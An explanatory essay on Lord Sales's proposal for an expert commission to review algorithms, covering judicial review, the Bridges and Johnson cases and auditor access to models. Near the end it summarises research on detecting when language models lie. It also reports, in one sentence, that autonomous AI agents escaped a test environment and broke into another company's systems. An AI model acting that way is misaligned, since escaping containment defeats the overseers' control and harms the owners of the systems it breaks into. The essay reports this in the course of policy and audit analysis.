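# Lord Sales's proposal for an expert commission on algorithms

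## Why did Lord Sales think a new public body was needed?

Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, has proposed that the state set up an expert commission to examine important algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) systems on behalf of the public. Coding technicians would staff the commission, with help from lawyers and ethicists. It would examine systems before they come into use if possible, and otherwise after deployment.

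Philip Sales became a barrister in 1985. In 1997 he became First Treasury Junior Counsel, the private barrister who represents the government in the civil courts. According to his official biography, the UK Supreme Court's *Lord Sales*, he joined the High Court in 2008, the Court of Appeal in 2014 and the Supreme Court in January 2019, and has been its Deputy President since January 2026. He therefore knew government decision-making both as a lawyer for the government and as a judge.

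Lord Sales made the proposal in London on 12 November 2019, in the Sir Henry Brooke Lecture for the British and Irish Legal Information Institute, a free online law service. The text of the lecture is Sales (2019), *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law*. The journal *Judicial Review* published a revised version in 2020. *Judicature*, a Duke University journal, printed Sales's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021), which keeps the argument and rewords some definitions. The Law Society's Gazette, in *SC judge calls for ‘expert commission’ on algorithms* (2019), reported that he had joined existing calls for regulation.

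### Algorithms, AI and judicial review

An algorithm is a set of rules that a person or machine follows step by step to solve a problem. In this debate it usually means rules in computer code. Sales used "AI" to mean computer activity that goes beyond this by directing and adapting itself, with results that even a well-informed person cannot predict. It may involve machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data instead of having a person write each one. In the *Judicature* version, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law*, he describes AI as a configuration of algorithms that can modify itself and create new algorithms in response to data.

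He conceded that there is no clear line between the two. For a lawyer, they differed in how far a human mind was behind the result. In *B2C2 v Quoine*, a 2019 Singapore case, two trading programs dealt with each other and a glitch led to automatic purchases of currency at about 1/250th of its true value. To decide whether there had been a mistake in the contract, the judge looked at what the programmers had believed and expected. Sales thought this search for a human mind would come to seem unreal as programs became more independent.

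Most of the 2019 lecture concerned algorithms in the narrower sense, because Lord Sales thought that was the stage society had reached. His later lectures on government use a wider term, automated decision-making (ADM), which covers everything from a computerised decision tree to AI. They also discuss judicial review at length. In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, but ordinarily not whether its decision was right.

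### Ignorance, secrecy and rigidity

Sales saw three connected problems. Lawyers, himself included, and the public know too little about code to judge it. Companies are unwilling to disclose the code they have used, mainly for commercial reasons, so even people who can read code struggle to work out what a system has done. Governments make this secrecy worse when they hire large technology companies to design and run public services, which he thought they did too willingly. The third problem is that code applies rules rigidly.

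Sales's most developed point was about the rigidity of code. He observed that law already works somewhat like an algorithm: if factors A, B and C are present, legal response Z should follow. But people apply the law, and much of its development has come from the small adjustments they make when a result conflicts with their moral sense of the case. Open-ended ideas such as justice and fairness also let a judge bring in values that the rule itself does not mention. Code leaves no room for this when it is applied. Sales took an example from Richard Susskind, a writer on law and technology who had commented on a draft of the lecture. Someone playing the card game Patience with a real pack can choose to break a rule and see what happens, but the computer version does not allow the move.

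Aristotle observed that lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so a rule will sometimes produce a result contrary to its purpose. His remedy was *epieikeia*, usually translated as equity, which lets whoever applies the rule adjust it to serve that purpose. Sales saw a coding algorithm as another rule laid down in advance, but one to which equity is far harder to add. He also feared that because code fixes who has power over whom and carries the unspoken biases of the people who wrote it, people would gradually come to see the arrangement as natural and not think to dispute it.

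The Patience example makes the human player look somewhat better than is warranted, because a person who is free to depart from the rules may do so for a good reason or may be cheating. Sales (2023), in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, himself counted consistency among the benefits of automation, since officials sometimes decide on a whim without being aware of it. Code is also not rigid in every respect, because a programmer can change the game overnight for every player at once. Automation moves discretion from officials who meet applicants to designers who never meet them. This shift is perhaps a better reason for scrutinising design than rigidity itself.

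The 2023 lecture gave two examples of what he called the "computer says no" type of mistake. In *HMRC v Tooth* (2021), a taxpayer had entered a loss in the free-text "white space" of his return instead of the box that the tax authority wanted. The authority alleged a deliberate inaccuracy, on the basis that its computer read each box separately and did not interpret it in context. The Supreme Court said that the computer had simply made a mistake, because a document in English does not change its meaning when a computer reads it.

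Australia's "robo-debt" system averaged income data from the tax authority to calculate what welfare claimants should have received, then raised debts for any apparent overpayment. Many of the debts were wrong. This case fits the diagnosis less well because the fault lay in the averaging, which someone who understood welfare payments could probably have spotted from a plain description of the method, without reading any code. Such errors call for other expertise as well as coding skill.

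### Expertise, mercy and the limits of rights

Sales also thought democracy was at stake. In *How Democracy Ends* (2018), David Runciman argues that modern democracy has appealed to people because it gives individuals a voice and, over the long run, a share in stability, prosperity and peace. He argues that democracy now finds it harder to provide both, because solving shared problems increasingly depends on technical expertise that the public cannot follow. He calls the result technocracy. Sales thought the dominance of code and AI was an important part of this shift towards technocracy. If citizens do not understand the systems that run public and commercial life, elections, government regulation and market competition become less effective at controlling those systems.

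Sales used Malcolm Bull's *On Mercy* (2019) to describe the same problem from the point of view of the person affected. Bull holds that mercy, more than justice, is the foundation of politics, because concessions to the vulnerable make the rule of the powerful more acceptable and so more stable. He argues that as people become vulnerable to machines, they should program the machines to be capable of mercy. Sales described the individual before an automated service as facing "an infernal machine" that took no account of any plea of extenuating circumstances. He accepted that no one could yet build a machine capable of mercy. One might add that the people whom robo-debt billed wrongly needed only a correct calculation, not mercy.

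The traditional response to power of this kind is to give citizens individual rights. Sales valued such rights and wanted more of them, including a right to know who holds and profits from one's personal information. But a right helps only people who know they have something to complain about and can find out enough to prove it. When the gap in knowledge and power is too wide, people cannot use their rights in practice. He concluded that the law should give those who design and operate the systems a duty to protect the interests of the people affected.

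Later evidence mostly supports him here. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), reported that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and nobody can enforce a right against a system they have never heard of. The Home Office's "visa streaming" tool, which gave risk ratings to visa applications, is a counter-example. Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, cites the 2020 announcement by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants that the Home Office would stop using it. But it took an organised campaign group to achieve this, and an applicant acting alone might never have learned that the tool existed.

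### From impact assessments to a commission

Sales argued that automated systems apply fixed rules at immense speed, which leaves little opportunity to intervene case by case. He therefore wanted someone to question a system at the design stage (*ex ante* review). He also wanted checks on its results and on individual decisions once it is running (*ex post* review).

Speed alone accounts for much of the argument for a new body. An error in a system that handles every case, unlike an error by one official, can affect thousands of people before a court hears the first complaint. The Joint Committee made the same point about AI in 2026, so this part of the argument is not limited to rule-based software.

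Inspection at the design stage might not reveal the fault. An expert can read the rules of a rule-based program and work out what will happen to a given applicant, but on Sales's own definition of AI, nobody can do this for a system that has learned its rules from data. Sales took up this problem in his later lectures, and in 2023 he adopted Jenna Burrell's account of opacity, the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its results. Burrell attributes opacity to deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill and the intrinsic complexity of machine learning, which can prevent even the people who built a system from understanding it.

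A commission with skilled staff and access to the code would deal with the secrecy and the lack of skill, but those measures would not overcome the complexity. Sales added in 2025 that bias in an opaque system may be very hard to detect until the system has made enough decisions for a pattern to show. Reading code before launch is therefore less useful for machine learning than for a decision tree, and trials and later checks on results are more useful. These also require technical experts, so there is still a case for having experts even though the case for early inspection is weaker.

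Sales looked to impact assessments as a way to review a system's likely effects on people before anyone adopts it. Departments already assess how new policies affect equality and the environment. In February 2019 the European Parliament had resolved that nobody should deploy algorithms in decision-making systems without an algorithmic impact assessment. Sales wanted checks for bias by gender, sexuality, class, age and ability, among other things.

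Lord Sales questioned who could assess algorithmic systems. A government department that has contracted out the design of a system because it believes the expertise is in the private sector may lack the expertise to assess it. Members of Parliament, who are supposed to scrutinise the department, are unlikely to have that expertise either, and the public lacks the necessary information. Major private systems might also need assessment, and the government would probably lack the expertise for that too.

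This is an empirical claim, and in 2019 Sales offered no survey of departments' capabilities to support it. He repeated the claim in more detail in 2023, saying that contractors may be reluctant to share information about their systems even in confidence, and that public authorities will often lack the resources or expertise to understand what they receive. The Joint Committee on Human Rights likewise found that organisations deploying AI are often less powerful than the developers and badly placed to identify risks. But it concluded, somewhat differently, that responsibility for preventing harm should lie with those best able to prevent it, above all the companies that create and shape the systems. The state would still need a way to check whether those companies had met that responsibility.

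Departments could also hire better engineers, an option Sales did not discuss. One argument for a separate body is that Parliament, the courts and the public need the same expertise, and companies may be more willing to share their code with one trusted body than with dozens of authorities. Another is that a department that has paid for a system and announced it has a strong incentive to find its effects acceptable, however skilled its staff. Sales put little emphasis on this second argument, though it may be the stronger one.

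Lord Sales considered leaving the work to universities and civil society, where groups of technologists and ethicists already existed. He valued their contribution but thought the issues were so large that the state should commit its own resources. His judgement about scale is reasonable and supports public spending on expertise, but it does not show whether the experts should sit in a new commission or in existing regulators.

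### When the software can bend

Sales acknowledged that, of the problems he identified in 2019, rigidity depended most on the software of the time. He expected AI to be able to recognise hard cases, since this is ultimately a matter of recognising patterns. Future systems might refer such cases to a human, or decide them as well as a judge does, "but we are not there yet". In April 2023 he still considered government decisions with no human involvement a remote prospect. In November 2025 he doubted that AI was well suited to judgements such as whether a person is of good character, and wanted human decision-makers to remain as "safety-valves".

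A year later his view had shifted somewhat. According to *Sales*, Hilborne's (2026) news report of a conference speech, he suggested that AI might take first-instance decisions in fields such as planning or welfare, subject to review by a human court. Current language models can interpret a note in the white space of a tax return, so a system built on one need not repeat the mistake in *Tooth*. But it may give different answers to two applicants in the same position, for reasons no one can reconstruct. Sales's 2019 objection still applies unchanged where departments rely on decision trees and fixed scoring rules.

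The shortage of knowledge, however, may be getting worse. In the same speech Sales warned that lawyers and judges who leave research and drafting to AI will lose the ability to check its work, and he suggested training some of them without it. Susskind, who gave him the Patience example, is less hopeful about the future of human judgement. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, reports his view that the need for it will not stop AI from taking on most of the lawyer's role. If he is right, fewer people will learn to question these systems through their ordinary work, and the state will have to deliberately train and employ people who can.

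## What would the commission do, and could it work?

Sales outlined the commission in a few pages of the 2019 lecture. Its staff would see commercially sensitive code on the strict condition that they kept it confidential. In return for this secrecy, the commission would invite representations from anyone with an interest, including civil society groups, and publish as much of each review as it could.

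He suggested Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, as a starting model. It checks draft laws for compatibility with human rights and reports any problems to Parliament. The model suits his wish for early scrutiny, because the Committee can object to a bill while it can still be changed. But every bill comes before Parliament as a public text, whereas a company or department can adopt an algorithm without showing it to anyone. Members of the Committee can also press their objections in debate and vote on them, while a commission of technicians would have to persuade somebody else to act.

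### Adviser, regulator or court

Sales offered three versions of the commission, in rising order of power. The first would provide expertise to government, Parliament, the courts and the public. Its staff would explain particular systems and keep reminding them that code is fallible and that people can change it. It would need good staff and a reliable way to obtain code. A government department could write access into its contracts with suppliers, but the commission would probably need a statutory power to demand the code of a system that a company runs for its own customers. Sales did not say whether a company could refuse.

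He also imagined an independent regulator like those for utilities. It would make sure that critical coding services were available to everyone and that services offered to the public met the relevant standards. Availability is a separate aim from catching errors, since a system that works as its owner intended may still harm people by shutting them out of an essential online service. Britain's energy regulator licenses suppliers and can fine them. A regulator of algorithms would need comparable powers to set standards, inspect systems, order changes and impose penalties.

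In the most ambitious version of Lord Sales's proposal, the commission would be "almost" a constitutional court. (UKAuthority, a trade news site that covered the lecture, quoted him as calling it "an arm of a constitutional court".) It would police baseline principles for code and make sure the code complied with human rights standards. For this it would need authority to declare a system unacceptable, and probably to stop its use. That would be a remarkable power in the UK, where judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament even if it is incompatible with human rights. They can, however, quash an unlawful government decision or policy, so a power to stop unlawful software would not be entirely new. The greater difficulty is competence, because deciding whether a fraud check intrudes too far on people's privacy means weighing competing interests, and skill in coding gives nobody special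 authority to do that.

Sales's idea of a two-way reference procedure would partly meet this difficulty. The commission could refer human rights issues on which it needed guidance to the courts, and a court could refer coding issues to the commission. Legislation would have to create the procedure, because British courts ordinarily decide disputes between parties and do not advise public bodies in the abstract. The legislation would also have to settle whether the commission's answer binds the judge or is only evidence that the parties may contest. This matters most where the commission has already approved the system in dispute, since it would then be reporting on its own work.

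Sales also did not say who would appoint or pay the commissioners, which systems would count as important, whether an unfavourable report would block a system, or what would happen to anyone who ignored the report. That is reasonable in a lecture, and he said that the main legal response to digital technology must come from legislation. But the answers determine which of the three bodies Parliament would be creating. An adviser that could not compel disclosure would have less power to obtain information than the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, who can already issue notices demanding it.

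### Approval before purchase

In his 2023 lecture, Sales added that public authorities might ask the commission to give an opinion on a system, or to certify it, before adopting it. He thought this would do much to overcome suppliers' reluctance to share information, if industry trusted the commission. He did not distinguish between an opinion and a certificate. In an opinion, the commission could set out a system's strengths and weaknesses and leave the decision to the department. If it issued a certificate, it would be assuring others that they could rely on the system, so it would need a fixed standard for certification and a rule for withdrawing the certificate when the supplier retrains the model.

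Sales noted that Rebecca Williams, a law professor at Oxford, had made a similar proposal. In *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, first published in 2021, she suggested "regulatory verification" by a body that would see commercially sensitive data in confidence, as the patent office does. Systems that passed would receive something like a kitemark, the British quality mark for products.

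Her argument started from the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check its facial recognition software for bias. The supplier had withheld details of its training data, the examples the software had learned from, citing commercial confidentiality. Williams thought it might be commercially unrealistic to expect every public authority to obtain such data by contract. If a trusted body checked the data instead, an authority that used a kitemarked system would comply with the duty.

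That last step may be too quick. The court called the duty non-delegable, although it accepted that the police could have satisfied themselves through independent verification. A kitemark would be good evidence, but a police force would still have to check whether the tests covered its own use of the software. A system that performs well on clear portraits may do worse on images of a crowd. Williams herself pointed out that the case dealt with only one set of tests. She wanted inspectors to see data, whereas Sales spoke in both lectures of access to code.

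### A hypothetical fraud model

Suppose a department wants to buy a machine learning model that scores benefit claims for fraud risk. The case and its figures are invented, but the Department for Work and Pensions has used a similar model on claims for advance payments. Sales said that model learned from past fraud cases and flagged suspicious claims for caseworkers to review first.

Before signing the contract, the department asks the commission for an opinion. The supplier hands over its code in confidence. The commission invites submissions, and a welfare charity warns that people with irregular wages can look suspicious on paper. The commission then runs the model on 10,000 past claims, including 200 that investigators had found fraudulent. The model flags 500 claims, including 120 of the 200.

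Whether this is a good result depends on the measure, and Williams explains several. Accuracy, the share of all claims that the model classifies correctly, is high at 95.4%, but a model that flagged nobody would score 98%. Sensitivity, the share of frauds that the model catches, is 60%. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is only 24%, so 380 honest people would come under suspicion. How many honest people a department may fairly investigate to catch one fraudster is not a technical question, so the lawyers and ethicists on the commission's staff would have as much to contribute as the coders.

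Next the commission compares groups. Of the 9,800 honest claimants, 2,000 belong to ethnic minorities, and the model has flagged 146 of them, or 7.3%. It has flagged 234 of the other 7,800, or 3%. Sales said in 2023 that such a gap can arise because the people who labelled the past cases were prejudiced, or because the data represent some groups poorly. Deleting ethnicity from the data may not help, because the model can rely on other information associated with it, such as a postcode.

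The commission's own test could have the same fault. "Fraudulent" here means that investigators found fraud, and they may have looked harder at some groups than at others. Investigating a random sample of claims from scratch would give a fairer test, but it would cost more and take longer.

The commission publishes its findings, leaving out trade secrets. If it is only an adviser, the department can buy the model anyway and defend the decision in Parliament or in court. If it is a regulator, it could require the supplier to reduce the gap first. If it has the powers of a constitutional court, it could forbid the purchase, perhaps after asking judges whether the gap was justifiable.

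If the model goes into use, Sales's 2019 design provides for a review of its results after a set time. He also suggested letting a dissatisfied person ask for a more detailed assessment, which he compared to an "advanced search option". The applicant would fill in a much longer form and receive closer scrutiny. This is more useful to someone whose claim the department has refused than to someone whose payment is late because of a fraud flag they haven't been told about.

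### Finding the systems, paying for the work and trusting the experts

Sales said the commission would need a "trawling mechanism" to find the algorithms that matter, but he admitted that this was "by no means straightforward", because the people who introduce them are scattered across society and around the world. According to OECD figures he cited, five countries, none of them in Europe, had developed between 70% and 100% of each of the 25 leading digital technologies of 2013 to 2016. He therefore accepted that for private systems the commission might have to rely more on testing and audits after deployment. He also hoped it would help set international standards and give the UK some influence over them.

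Algorithms should be easier to find in the public sector, since a department should know what it has bought. Yet to show how much the government had automated, Sales relied on a register compiled by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, which had identified over 40 algorithms, and he said the true extent was difficult to judge. A legal duty to notify the commission before adopting a system would work better than a search for systems already in use. Parliament could place a similar duty on companies that use important systems on people in the UK, wherever the developers are. It would still have to define "important", and technical sophistication would be a poor guide, since Australia's robo-debt scheme did its damage just by averaging people's incomes.

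Examination after deployment is also weaker than it may appear. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by how much they can access. An outside regulator investigating an incident typically has "black-box" access, which covers only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour unless whoever holds the model cooperates. A business that uses another company's model typically has "grey-box" access, which includes the logs and the instructions in force but not the model's internal workings. For a foreign system, the commission might therefore learn more by demanding records from the British business using it than by writing to the developer.

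Sales said that proper scrutiny would not be cheap but would be proportionate to the risks. He gave no estimate, so the claim is hard to test. One examination could serve every authority that buys the same product, which would save some money. A levy on suppliers could pay the remaining cost, though the commission would then depend financially on the industry it inspected. The commission would be more likely to fail because it had too few staff to use its extensive powers. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, observe that data protection authorities may already have the legal power to audit algorithms, but may lack the resources and typically choose other forms of investigation.

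Sales also conceded that his plan meant "an expert elite monitoring an expert elite". He thought this was to some degree unavoidable, because the commission is meant to have experts do what society cannot do for itself. His remedy was to make its procedures and reports as open as possible. Confidentiality limits that remedy, since outsiders could not check the commission's reading of code they are not allowed to see.

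But they could check its arithmetic. In the fraud example, the commission could publish a table of how many honest and dishonest claimants the model flagged in each group, and anyone could recalculate the gap. Zaccour and colleagues found that such tables remain reliable even after the publisher adds random noise to protect individuals' privacy, as long as the sample is large. Representations from outsiders would also help. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests.

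### What can experts learn from the code?

Reading code is least useful for machine learning, because the part that people write may be a fairly standard procedure for fitting a model to data. A claimant's score then depends on a large set of numbers that the procedure produces. An expert who read the code of the hypothetical fraud model would find no instruction to treat minorities differently, and perhaps no mention of ethnicity.

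Confidential access would overcome the deliberate secrecy that Burrell describes only if it covered whatever the company was concealing. In the South Wales case, the company concealed the make-up of the training data. In 2023 Sales listed training data among the information that public authorities might seek from contractors, but he still described the commission's access in terms of code. Parliament would need to define that access more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for access to material such as training data, source code, documents and logs, and reports that leading AI companies currently give outsiders very little of it.

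Some algorithms would remain too complex to understand even if they were fully disclosed. In his lecture, Sales gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat a grand master at the board game Go in 2016 using strategies that its programmer could not explain. But people can measure what a system does without understanding how it works. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a fraud detection algorithm for childcare benefits using only tables of its past decisions, broken down by group. The institute could not query the model or see the data behind individual cases. Zaccour and colleagues recount that the institute's analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

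The commission should itself specify what data suppliers send, because a supplier that made that choice could mislead it while appearing helpful. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one of which predicted reoffending among people on parole in the US state of Georgia. The full data showed a gap of seven percentage points to the disadvantage of Black people. With only 1,000 records, more than a tenth of the samples showed a disadvantage for white people instead, and with 500 records a quarter did. Leaving out a single important variable could also mislead the auditors. Synthetic data, which imitates real records to protect privacy, consistently understated the gaps.

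Internal access to a model helps with some tasks more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained thousands of small models and gave simulated auditors different amounts of data, computing power and internal access. When the task was to estimate the gap between two groups, more data and computing power generally improved the estimate considerably. Internal access added little, which makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs.

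The result was very different when the auditors had to detect cheating, in which the simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to another, similar case. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however much data they had. Auditors with internal access did better, but on average they were still far from perfect. These were small models with five inputs each, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real fraud model. But the auditors who saw only answers failed because a plausible answer does not reveal which case produced it, and that is true of models in general.

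This suggests a use for confidential access that Sales did not mention. If the commission holds a complete copy of the model, it can run the model on its own computers with its own test cases, and the supplier cannot substitute answers. For machine learning, the right to run a system may be more useful than the right to read it. But a test can miss circumstances that arise only in real use, and the supplier may later change the version the department uses, so the commission would need to repeat its tests on live results, as Sales intended.

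Language models would be even harder to assess. Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise when a language model was lying, using signals from inside four models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the best-equipped detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. A commission would therefore need staff who could devise new tests, because one standard test would not be enough to approve a department's chatbot.

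To do any of this, the commission would need a legal power to compel suppliers to cooperate. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions fixed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A commission that relied on suppliers' goodwill could expect similar limits.

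## Could the courts examine algorithms without a commission?

Courts already have some of the power a commission would need, since a judge can order a party to hand over documents. In later lectures, Lord Sales considers how far judges could examine algorithms themselves. The main obstacle is that judicial review procedure seldom requires a judge to find out how a machine works.

In judicial review the judge asks whether a public body followed a fair procedure, stayed within its legal powers and reached a decision open to a reasonable body. In some cases the judge also asks whether the decision was proportionate. As Sales explained in November 2025, the court does not normally have to settle disputed facts. Judges therefore work from written statements, rarely hear witnesses and admit expert evidence only when they reasonably need it. They do not ordinarily order disclosure of documents,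 relying instead on the duty of candour, under which the public body must explain all the relevant facts, including those that damage its case. This works when officials know the facts, but a department whose supplier keeps a model's workings secret can tell the court very little about them, even if it is fully candid.

Claimants must also apply promptly, and within three months of the grounds for the claim arising, unless the court extends the time. They then have to persuade a judge that their case is arguable before it can go to a full hearing. Someone challenging an algorithm may need the authority's own information to do that, and it is unclear when the authority has to provide it. In the conference paper *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Sales (2024) pointed to two conflicting High Court rulings on the duty of candour. In 2022 the court accepted that the duty applies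 to the letters exchanged before a claim begins, but in 2023 it said that the duty usually arises only once a judge has allowed the claim to proceed.

Judicial review also focuses on individual cases. The court has no formal procedure for examining together all the claims that involve the same algorithm. People harmed by the same flaw may therefore complain to different judges, each of whom sees only one odd decision.

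### Facial recognition in Cardiff

The Court of Appeal met several of these difficulties in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). In 2017 the force began a trial of live facial recognition. Cameras filmed passers-by, and software compared measurements of their faces with those of 400 to 800 people on a watchlist. Each comparison produced a similarity score. If the score passed a set threshold, the software alerted an officer, who compared the two pictures and decided whether to act. The software immediately deleted the facial data of everyone it did not match. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments.

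Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near the cameras twice, in a Cardiff shopping street and at a defence exhibition. Supported by the campaign group Liberty, he argued that the police had breached his right to privacy, data protection law and the public sector equality duty. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019. In August 2020, more than three years after the police began their trial of the cameras, the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds.

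On privacy, the problem was the discretion left to officers. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, an interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", which means that accessible rules must protect people against arbitrary use of the power. The force's policy let officers put anyone they wanted intelligence about on the watchlist, and did not limit where they could use the cameras. The force's data protection impact assessment was therefore flawed, because it had assumed that the system complied with the right to privacy.

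Bridges lost on proportionality. The court weighed the benefits of the two deployments against their effect on him alone, because he had framed his claim that way. It accepted that a challenge to a general policy might require a wider view, but added that a negligible intrusion does not count for more because other people suffer it too. That reasoning is defensible where software deletes facial data almost at once, but it means a court may give little weight to a small harm spread over half a million people. A commission reviewing the whole system would start with the total harm.

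The evidence on the equality duty shows more clearly what the court lacked. Dominic Edgell, a police constable, had reviewed 290 alerts and found that 208 were wrong. The error rate was 66% for alerts about men and 82% for alerts about women, although some of the wrong alerts about women involved two watchlist faces with very generic features. About 98% of the correct alerts and a similar share of the wrong ones were about people recorded as white north European. Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias.

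The court did not accept this as an answer, because Edgell did not know the sex or ethnicity of everyone who had walked past the cameras. On his figures, only about three of the wrong alerts concerned people from other ethnic groups. That would be a low rate if 50,000 people from those groups had walked past, but a high one if only 500 had. Nobody could work out the true rate, because the force had deleted the data to protect people's privacy.

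Neither the expert evidence nor the judges established whether the software was biased. Anil Jain, a computer scientist giving evidence for Bridges, said that he could not assess it for bias without details of its training data. Paul Roberts, who worked for the supplier's group, withheld those details but said that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. The judges said it was not their role in judicial review to decide between the two men. They did not need to, because the equality duty concerns the process a public body follows. The force had breached that duty by failing to check the software properly, so Bridges won.

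A commission could probably have found out before the trial started, by running the software on people whose sex and ethnicity it knew, at the threshold the police intended to use. The threshold matters because a lower one catches more wanted people but also produces more false alarms.

Testing the software would not have settled who belonged on the watchlist or where the police should put the cameras. Lawyers on the commission's staff might have noticed that the policy did not answer either question, and warned the force. The High Court and the Court of Appeal disagreed about whether the existing rules were legally adequate, so the commission's opinion on that could only have been provisional. The Court of Appeal declined to write the missing policy, leaving that to the police or the Home Secretary.

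### When the fault is in the rule

*Bridges* depended partly on technical facts that the court could not obtain. But in the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), anyone could have found the fault by checking a calendar. The case concerned universal credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Each month a computer counted the wages a claimant had received during a fixed assessment period and reduced the benefit accordingly.

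Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month, paid on the last working day. Her assessment period ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. When the month ended on a weekend, her employer paid her early, so two wages could fall into one period and none into the next. Her benefit dropped sharply and then rose again, which made it hard to budget. She also lost money permanently. As a parent, she could earn £292 a month, at the April 2020 rate, before her benefit fell by 63p for each extra pound. She could not use this allowance in a period with no wages, which at those rates would have cost her about £184 each time.

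The government replied that an automated calculation for millions of claimants needed clear, simple inputs. The judges held that the result was irrational. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, an August lecture in Singapore, Sales (2025) took the case as a sign that courts are unlikely to put algorithmic efficiency before claimants' rights.

In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, the legal academic Meers attributes the problem to the design of the computer system. That is fair in that the government had chosen a rule that suited automation. But the government argued that the computer did just what the regulations required, so a commission that only checked the code against the regulations would have approved it. A commission that ran a few years of ordinary pay dates through the system might well have caught the fault. The Act allowed ministers to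 average income over a longer period, which would have reduced the problem, although averaging was what went wrong in Australia's robo-debt scheme. Whether to average depends on how people are paid and how long they can wait for money.

The ruling took time to benefit other claimants. Ministers put amending regulations before Parliament that October, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. Yet in *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), an appeal about the legal effect of *Johnson*, an Upper Tribunal judge set aside four decisions the department had made about another claimant in 2020.

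### How Lord Sales's emphasis changed

In 2019 the commission was Sales's main proposal, and the courts had a supporting role. By the time of the Prato paper, his main subject was how judges should adapt. He said there that any framework for regulating AI would need judicial review, though not as the only or even the primary method.

In Singapore he used *Bridges* and *Johnson* to answer the criticism that judicial review comes too late. A judgment corrects a past mistake, but it also states principles that government lawyers will apply when they advise on the next system, so it can have some of the influence that Sales had wanted from review at the design stage. He also argued that no single mechanism is enough. He compared judicial review with voluntary guidance, data protection law and the European Union's AI Act, and expected British courts to fill gaps because the UK had no comprehensive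 AI statute.

The argument is sound but incomplete. After *Bridges*, any police force that takes legal advice should know that it must ask whether its software is biased. But the judgment gave forces no test to run and no figure for an unacceptable difference between groups, and it did not make suppliers more willing to cooperate. Courts can also give guidance only on the disputes people bring to them.

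Sales did not mention the commission in Singapore, but this does not mean he had given it up. The proposal appears in a footnote to the Prato paper and again, in the same words, in the lecture he gave to government lawyers three months after Singapore.

### Changes to court procedure

In that November 2025 lecture, Sales also repeated proposals for procedural changes from the Prato paper. He wanted public bodies to owe the duty of candour before a claim begins if the challenge is to an automated decision. He also wanted judges to be more willing to extend the three-month limit, since outsiders may need longer to gather evidence about an opaque system, and to look for claims that point to a common fault and deal with them together, for instance by trying a few pilot cases.

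Sales's most important suggestion is that, if there are signs of a wider fault, the court could require the authority to explain how the system works and what results it produces, beyond the claimant's own case. His reason was that the authority has the information. In *Bridges* the authority did not have it, but the change might still help, because a department that expects to explain a model in court has good reason to demand the details before buying it.

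Sales went further in the Prato paper, suggesting that if an authority could not explain how its system worked, courts might have to presume the decision was unlawful and require a human official to decide again. He left this out of the November lecture without saying why. Applied strictly, the presumption could rule out many machine learning systems, including some that make fewer mistakes than officials do.

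Sales accepted that judges would need to hear more from experts, and sometimes let each side cross-examine the other side's experts. Where code is commercially sensitive, the court could set up a "confidentiality ring", a small group of people allowed to see it, as courts do in competition cases. He acknowledged that this would be expensive and slow. He also thought judges might have to devise orders that give an authority time to repair a generally effective system rather than scrap it at once.

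These changes would make it much easier to bring a good claim, but a claim would still depend on someone learning of the system, finding lawyers and being willing to sue. Each new case might also need its own experts, whereas a permanent commission could reuse what it had learned about a product. Courts have other advantages: they are independent of the government, usually sit in public and can make orders that bind the government.

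### Faults in a whole system

Better procedure would not remove a limit that Sales helped to set. In *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), a convicted child sex offender challenged the guidance for a scheme to disclose information about such offenders. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed his appeal in a judgment that Sales wrote with Lord Burnett (Kingsley Napley, 2021).

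The court held that a policy is not unlawful merely because it creates a risk of unfair decisions. Judges must ask whether officials can operate the policy lawfully, or whether it is clear from the outset that it will lead to unlawful treatment in "a material and identifiable number of cases". Anyone whom officials have treated unfairly can still challenge the decision in their own case.

If someone used this test against the invented fraud model that flags 380 honest claimants, the department could reply that a wrong flag is not in itself unlawful and that caseworkers can correct it before anyone loses money. The claimant would have to show that unlawful decisions were bound to follow, and in what sort of cases. This may take extensive testing with machine learning, whereas a calendar is enough to work out in advance who will suffer under a fixed rule like the one in *Johnson*.

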